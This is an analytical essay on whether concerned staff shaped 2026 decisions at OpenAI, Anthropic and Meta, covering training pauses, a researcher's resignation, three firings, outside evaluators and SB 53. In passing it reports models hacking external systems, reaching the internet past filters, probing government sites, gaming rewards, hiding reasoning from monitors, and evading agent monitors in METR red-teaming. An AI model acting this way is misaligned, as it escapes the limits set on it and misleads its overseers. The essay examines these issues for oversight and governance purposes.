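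Meta is the only company where the petition exposed an open disagreement among its leaders. On the day Zhao, its chief scientist, signed, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that the rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told The New York Times that controlling the technology tightly would mean "abandoning our values". Meta's 62 signatures are more informative than Anthropic's 533 because the signers were contradicting their chief executive. The following week, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system during a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). No training pause at Meta has become public, nor has any other effect of the signatures.

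### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August, three weeks after the petition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

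The order of events makes it unlikely that the petition caused this pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 21 July, it was accepting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The incident is therefore enough to explain the earliest restrictions, and Altman's alarm helps to explain why he accepted slower research.

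OpenAI had also pledged, under its Preparedness Framework, to pause development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it could build better controls. Nolan reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have reached that threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, which it was then preparing for release, might have critical hacking abilities. But if the two-week pause was over by 18 August, as the company's wording suggests, it must have begun by 4 August. The formal decision about Astra therefore probably didn't start the restrictions, though it may have extended them.

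The government gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. Officials had recently forced it to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. By 10 August, members of Congress were also promoting a bill for an AI "kill switch". An executive who feared heavier restrictions might have paused training to avoid them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares. Another break-in could have frightened investors. These pressures are hard to separate from the incident because it strengthened all of them.

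Employees must have influenced what happened during the pause. Security staff traced the break-in, and engineers decided case by case which work could safely resume. OpenAI moved some people from other projects to security, safety and alignment. But none of this required employees to overcome opposition from their leaders, and nobody has reported that staff threatened to quit or refused to continue training. OpenAI would very probably have paused even without the petition.

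The pause also did not slow OpenAI's next models for long. On 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the "warning shot", OpenAI began training a stronger model. It released Astra less than a week later. The pause met the wishes of an employee who wanted time to repair the test environment, but not of one who wanted the company to stop building more capable models.

### Anthropic's pause

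Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were strong enough, and it repeated this days before OpenAI's announcement. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some work after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had also halted reinforcement learning in higher-risk training environments for several weeks to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement.

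The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security conditions before its members could return to their usual work. This is one of the clearest examples of capabilities staff making a lab safer. They applied their technical skills to a problem their leaders had decided to fix, so it doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. A worried researcher might do such work more willingly than one who saw it as an interruption, but either could have done it.

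Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety ahead of share listings worth perhaps a trillion dollars each. Competition may explain when Anthropic announced its pause, but it doesn't explain the pause itself very well. A lab pausing mainly for its reputation would probably have told people sooner, whereas Anthropic had kept quiet about the pause and had been arguing in public that none was necessary.

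A fifth of Anthropic's staff signed the petition, but the company's pauses are not clear evidence that employee pressure worked. The chief executive also signed, and the three incidents had given him a specific fault to fix. The pauses covered the tests and training environments connected with that fault. A staff campaign for a general slowdown would presumably have led to a different kind of pause. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned in September, soon after the company disclosed what it had done.

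### The wider pause and the new rules

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. It was supposed to practise searching on a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October.

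This stop was much broader than the one in August, and OpenAI had a stronger internal reason for it. The safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. After the first assumption failed, the company had no valid argument for continuing. A written safety case gives employees a good way to influence a decision, because they can point to the sentence that is no longer true. Testers with doubts about HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT, had no comparable document to point to.

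But publicity may have influenced how far the pause went. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. The testing organisation Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had stopped the affected run before this news came out, but it is less clear whether the company would have stopped everything else if federal agencies hadn't been involved.

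President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But lawmakers and outside experts wanted the labs to slow down, and by then Altman and Amodei were publicly saying they wanted that too. OpenAI employees may have argued privately for the wider pause, but the security failure and the leaders' stated position are enough to explain it.

The rules that followed could matter more than the pauses. In August, OpenAI began requiring automated monitors on all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The monitors check for signs of unauthorised access or sabotage and alert on-call staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of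 the activities it covers.

This changed what employees could do without asking an executive. In May, tests could go on even after a team noticed a model on the internet. Under the August rule, a researcher or security engineer who can't explain an alert is supposed to stop the work, and a colleague who wants to continue has to show that the alert is false. The rule still depends on people being willing to use it during an expensive run. A risk-aware engineer might be less inclined than a typical replacement to dismiss an alert at the 29th minute, and this may be the most concrete advantage such a person would have in the episode.

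On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that frontier training would now run without an internet connection, and that work would stop automatically if monitors detected a model getting online. Staff can also order research jobs to stop, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds. Automatic stops are sensible because they make safety depend less on who is on duty, but they also leave less room for an individual's courage or judgement to make a difference.

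OpenAI's leaders also wanted these rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that could hack systems on their own. It quoted Pachocki describing "an incredible feeling of urgency". Employees designed the new controls, but a public break-in had already removed most of the internal arguments against adopting them.

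### From talk of slowing down to limits

In September, the Financial Times reported a rift over how to slow down in practice. The petition had left that question open, so people who wanted to build emergency brakes for later could sign it alongside people who wanted to use them immediately. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, and he supported safety tests, independent auditors and shared standards. That month, OpenAI also promised to work with other labs on standards, with or without government support. It said it would push for countries to take a compatible approach to slowing or halting AI development, and accepted that models might improve more slowly as a result. This was close to what Schulman had asked for in July, although OpenAI could have reached the same view without him.

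Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that labs should use perplexity to compare their models and to help set shared safety standards. Perplexity is 2 to the power L, where L is a model's average prediction error in bits per piece of text. A model with an error of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Reducing the error to 2.9 bits lowers perplexity to about 7.5.

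A limit based on perplexity would apply to what training achieves instead of how much computing power it uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs agreed to extra safety checks for any model with a perplexity below 7. A lab that found a way to get below 7 with half the usual computing power would still face those checks, whereas it could stay under a limit on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who liked this advantage. The employee wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it "directionally much better than just compute".

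Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, so it misses the many abilities that labs add later through reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI paused in August. Labs would also need to test their models on the same text for the figures to be comparable. But OpenAI's research had linked lower perplexity to models doing more without written reasoning, so it could be a useful sign that a model was about to become harder to monitor.

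Pachocki published some of OpenAI's perplexity figures with the proposal, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the lab's progress. He had the authority to publish them because he ran the research. If risk-aware capabilities staff can influence a lab's largest decisions, a chief scientist is the most likely to do so, and Pachocki had worried about monitorability since OpenAI built its first reasoning models. But Altman also wanted shared limits, so even Pachocki's influence is hard to measure from outside.

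Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a series of thresholds and said developers should have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would concern how well people could monitor a model. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) pointed out that the proposal did not specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence developers would need to pass the check. The month before, OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, including two who had publicly called for several labs to commit to keeping models' reasoning readable.

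## A pretraining researcher's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Most people who had previously left labs with similar warnings had worked on safety or governance.

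In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for four months, and that employees have to stay for six before any shares vest. He therefore left with no Anthropic equity about ten weeks before the company's stock market debut, though he still had some in OpenAI. He pointed out that he no longer gained anything by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which makes it harder to suspect his warnings of being advertising, as people often do with warnings about powerful AI. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry altogether rather than moving to a rival.

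### Coxon's argument

In posts reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon began by predicting that superhuman systems would soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that he also told The Wall Street Journal events could slip out of human control by the end of 2027.

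He then explained why people who believe this carry on, giving a different reason for each company. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no other company would act as responsibly. He considered neither company responsible. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes two more posts, in which Coxon objected to starting the endgame of AI development "from a private company's Slack" and suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

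Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He feared that the pressure to race would force a company to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He finally left because of the pressure to race, combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor and that routinely recognised when researchers were testing them.

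He had done the same kind of work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so his comparison of their workforces is unusually direct evidence on whether risk-aware staff change a lab. If he is right, a workforce that understood the danger did not stop Anthropic from racing, though it may have made the company race more carefully. But this is one person's impression, and he spent far less time at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

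The reasoning Coxon rejected at Anthropic closely resembles the usual defence of taking a capabilities job, which is that someone less worried would otherwise do it. A researcher who joined a lab for that reason will probably find it hard to reject the company's version of the argument, even if the lab becomes much more dangerous.

Nothing public indicates that Coxon objected inside either company before he resigned. He may have had no decision at Anthropic to object to, since he hadn't seen the company cut corners. His complaint was about the race itself, which his managers couldn't have stopped. We therefore learn little from his case about how Anthropic treats a pretraining researcher who challenges a specific decision.

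### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Anthropic employees had seldom confirmed such warnings in public, but this time several did. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

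Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks said researchers had no reliable way to align advanced systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, a third safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

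Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, which was about the end of this decade. It is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

Neither Hubinger nor Marks offered much justification for staying. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which explains the companies' behaviour better than it defends an employee's. Amodei gave a fuller defence on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing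 to hold them back. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

If Amodei is right, a safety researcher who thinks the danger is high has more reason to stay, because there is more risk to reduce. This defence suits Hubinger and Marks better than it would have suited Coxon, because their work is meant to make models safer. Coxon's work made the next model more powerful, and would have reduced risk only indirectly, by keeping a careful company ahead.

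Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, thinks Anthropic's employees are extremely overconfident about managing recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors. In his view, some of them accept that they may eventually need to stop and argue that everyone else should too, but think that time hasn't come yet. He believes they are wrong, though he concedes that the answer isn't obvious. An employee who keeps waiting for a clearer moment could stay until it was too late to stop.

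### Attention and politics

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Leike's resignation post in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's in February drew about 1 million (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The difference may be consistent with the forum commenter's view that colleagues would find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a worried "safety person". Leike had been much more senior than Coxon, but he ran a safety team.

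Too much else had changed since 2024 to test that idea with the numbers. paddo credits the replies, because Hubinger and the others turned one person's claim into something closer to a disclosure. Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. Americans had turned against data centres over the previous few months, with at least 71% opposing one in their area, and the summer's hacking incidents were still in the news. He also describes "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. Coxon also got publicity from The Wall Street Journal, which ran an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post.

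Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but paddo notes that he had started drafting it before Coxon resigned. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the warning left the public anxious and unsure what to do. This is a little unfair, because Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, though he had said little about who would impose it or how it would work.

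### What Anthropic did next

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether the company followed its own safety practices. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

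Although Amodei's essay came less than a week after Coxon resigned, Anthropic had already been moving in this direction. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic supported coordinated pacing and promised to say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute. The two developments that Amodei said had convinced him, AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face, also came before the resignation. Coxon may have hastened the essay or made it more forceful, but Anthropic would probably have published something similar without him.

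Amodei also disagreed with Coxon about what to do. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Embedded evaluators did not resolve Coxon's objection that private companies were making the decision, because they could check Anthropic's conduct but not choose its speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar objection to Amodei's essay, questioning whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

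Coxon kept campaigning after he left. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) put the crowd at around a hundred. The protesters wanted the government to ban recursive self-improvement, or the labs to give it up voluntarily. Anthropic raised $81 billion that day in the largest share listing on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

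Eleven days later, Amodei proposed a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself. These steps partly met the protesters' demand. But Amodei had identified the same danger in September, and many other critics were pressing him about it by then, so it is impossible to tell how much Coxon contributed to the change.

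### The unreleased models and the delayed training run

The employees' fears about unreleased models, which Mills reported on 24 November, were much like Coxon's. Some of Mills's sources said that the companies' most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. They also worried that reinforcement learning was teaching models to bypass safety guardrails when cheating earned a higher score. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

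An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay to pretraining, and on 30 November Amodei gave details of what was probably the same delay. Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. It would use the time to improve alignment and make its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) harder to steal. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the company might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

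Amodei disclosed other delays. Anthropic had held back some launches because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Dozens of people, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, had moved indefinitely to safety and security work. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

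Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that employees who own shares won't always lose money when their company slows down. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially as there were rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The public still doesn't know who proposed the delay. Mills's article can't have caused it, because the spokesperson told her about the delay before the article came out. Worried employees may have argued for it earlier, and Coxon's resignation may have helped them.

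But the leaders also had their own reasons. Amodei had publicly favoured slower progress since September, and Anthropic's models were becoming much more valuable to a thief. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A lab with such models would want better security whatever its pretraining researchers thought.

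### Whether he could have done more by staying

Coxon probably gave up little influence over Anthropic's largest decisions, because he was a recent arrival in a company of thousands. If he had stayed until November, he could have argued for delaying the next pretraining run, the big decision closest to his work, but Amodei chose to delay it even without him there.

He may have given up more influence over everyday engineering. Anthropic's August account describes a lot of this work. In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model after noticing signs that it was gaming its rewards. In April, it paused changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) for about a month so that staff could repair them. They flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewarding cheating. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed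 the automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A worried researcher who took those warnings seriously could have made a model safer more directly than he could by posting on X.

That was reinforcement learning, and Coxon worked on pretraining. But Anthropic had moved some pretraining researchers to safeguards and security in the spring, and it was moving more in November. If he had stayed, he might have ended up doing safety work.

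By leaving, Coxon gained a far larger audience than he could have had inside the company. He also gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to tell the public how worried they were. On the available evidence, his departure did more for the public debate than a few more months of pretraining research would have done for Anthropic's safety. It is much harder to show that his departure changed a decision at either lab.

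His departure could still affect whom Anthropic can hire. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, researchers have some influence over labs through their choice of employer. Coxon sent a weaker signal of this kind because he left the industry instead of joining a more careful competitor.

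The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also urged other employees to reconsider their work. One resignation barely changes the average level of concern among thousands of people. But if the colleagues who most agree with him also leave, the remaining staff will be less concerned about risk, an effect known as evaporative cooling. The next time someone resigns with a warning, there may be nobody senior left at the company to confirm it.

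## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

About three weeks after Coxon chose to leave Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs within the rules as they understood them. Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could affect staff influence, because employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs may become more careful about objecting.

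### What each side says

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). A week later the researchers published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next morning that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

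Besides his work on monitorability, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in at Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He also wrote in the letter that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

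Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. She says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. In her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

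Balesni says he kept his managers informed about his talks with other companies on monitorability and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The letter doesn't say what reason OpenAI gave him. On X, he wrote that the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Nobody publicly disputes that Korbak's work involved talking to METR, or that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was the handling of information. The dispute is over whether the three researchers broke the rules that applied at the time, and whether their safety work was the real reason. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. This doesn't contradict Korbak, because a company that fired someone for what he sent to METR could accurately describe that as mishandling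 information.

OpenAI has not disclosed which documents were involved, which rules the researchers broke, or whether it had warned them first. It may have good legal reasons for saying little about former employees. But the three researchers describe conduct that has little in common, so it is hard to guess what pattern the investigation found. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

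Some evidence counts against the simplest version of Balesni's charge. Pachocki, the chief scientist, had said publicly that monitorability was getting worse, and Micah Carroll had called for limits agreed between labs. No one has reported that OpenAI punished either of them, so holding such views was evidently not enough to get someone fired. Korbak and Balesni had also been in close contact with outsiders, which may have broken a rule but was also how they hoped to get anything done about monitorability.

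Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 looks similar in some ways. By his account, summarised in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security, shared it with the board after a serious incident, and was reprimanded for sharing it. He told Patel that the leak OpenAI later fired him for was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, which he thought was normal practice at the company. His account is also one-sided, but if both accounts are roughly right, OpenAI's staff had been unsure for more than two years what they could show to outside researchers.

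### Who could have reviewed the decision

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The Safety and Security Committee is potentially the most powerful of the three. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described it as an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that would oversee critical safety and security measures for developing and releasing models.

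The committee's members are also supposed to put the mission first. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, says the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. It isn't clear that this duty covers the dismissal of three employees, because a company can treat that as a personnel matter even when the employees worked on safety and the disagreement is over who may talk to outside investigators.

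None of the three bodies appears to have answered the letter publicly, though they may have answered privately. No staff petition supporting the researchers has become public either. Forlini describes continuing argument inside the company. Wang told her former colleagues that if they didn't take a stand, others would be pushed out too. The letter ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the sentence employees posted in 2023 in support of Altman.

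Staff also knew very little when they demanded Altman's return, so lack of information can't fully explain a quieter response in 2026. But employees who wanted to defend Korbak, Wang and Balesni would have had to oppose their own executives, with no job offer from Microsoft and no sign that the company might collapse.

### Outside evaluators after the dismissals

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or greatly reduce outside evaluators' access. On 12 September, shortly after Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, Altman had pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

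OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On 22 October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which described several ways that an AI agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitors. In mid-November, the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
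- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

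METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Transluce will see models' raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Few outsiders had seen nearly this much of a frontier lab's work before the summer of 2026.

The access is still much narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI seems to be retreating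 from its commitment. He points out that the company described the agreements as meeting its obligations under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

The limits on publication could matter more than the limits on access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full findings, but it could not tell the public. Several of the most worrying events of 2026 involved unreleased models.

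Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also means that an employee who tells Apollo about a problem can't count on the public hearing of it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

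Anthropic gave METR better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, it said that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although those examiners have legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish, so the two companies differ most in their treatment of METR.

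It is unclear whether the fear expressed in the letter was justified. Outside scrutiny of OpenAI grew after the dismissals, but much less than Altman had said it would. The shortfall is hard to attribute to the dismissals, because OpenAI was already setting conditions for outside assessors before they happened. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that the company had published seven principles for these assessors, including that it should have time to fix problems before anyone published them. The letter may also have helped to protect METR's access, since ending that access a few weeks later would have seemed to prove the researchers right. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and its terms will be better evidence of whether Altman's pledge still stands.

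### What protects an employee who objects

Company policy and the law are the main protections for an employee who thinks a lab is making a dangerous mistake, and both work best when someone has broken a rule.

OpenAI says its policy for raising concerns prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. Employees can also use an anonymous hotline. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations. They are well placed to investigate fraud or harassment, but less so to decide whether a model needs another month of testing.

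The same policy, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, shows why contact with outsiders is risky. Its examples of misconduct that employees should report include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties", improper access to systems and mishandling restricted data. A researcher who sends an evaluator too much information may see this as raising a concern, while the company treats it as misconduct. Whether it is misconduct depends on what counts as authorised, which is roughly what Korbak and OpenAI disagree about.

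Other companies have told the public even less. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier lab. It said that Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its RSP, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. The comparison is undated, so some of them may have published theirs since.

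California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these protections legal force. A developer of frontier models may not punish a covered employee for reporting either of two things:

1. that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
2. that the company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by failing to follow the safety framework that the law makes large developers publish.

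The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and must make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

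The first category covers some lawful decisions, which makes SB 53 stronger than California's older whistleblower law. The older law protects employees in general, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law. But under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

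Most decisions that staff have argued about would be hard to fit into this definition. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT more flattering may have harmed vulnerable people one at a time rather than in a single incident. An architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to read might contribute to a disaster several years later, but an employee would struggle to call that danger specific. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows if a company publishes the new version and its reasons. An employee who reported a breach of that commitment while it was in force would have had a much stronger case than one who objected to its removal.

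SB 53 also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably qualified, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon probably wouldn't. The law therefore gives most capabilities staff no protection when they object.

SB 53 also does not cover reports to a journalist, another company or an outside evaluator. If Korbak is right that OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR, the law would do little for him unless he could show that the company was really punishing him for something he had told his managers or the government. The same would apply to Balesni if OpenAI fired him over his talks with other labs.

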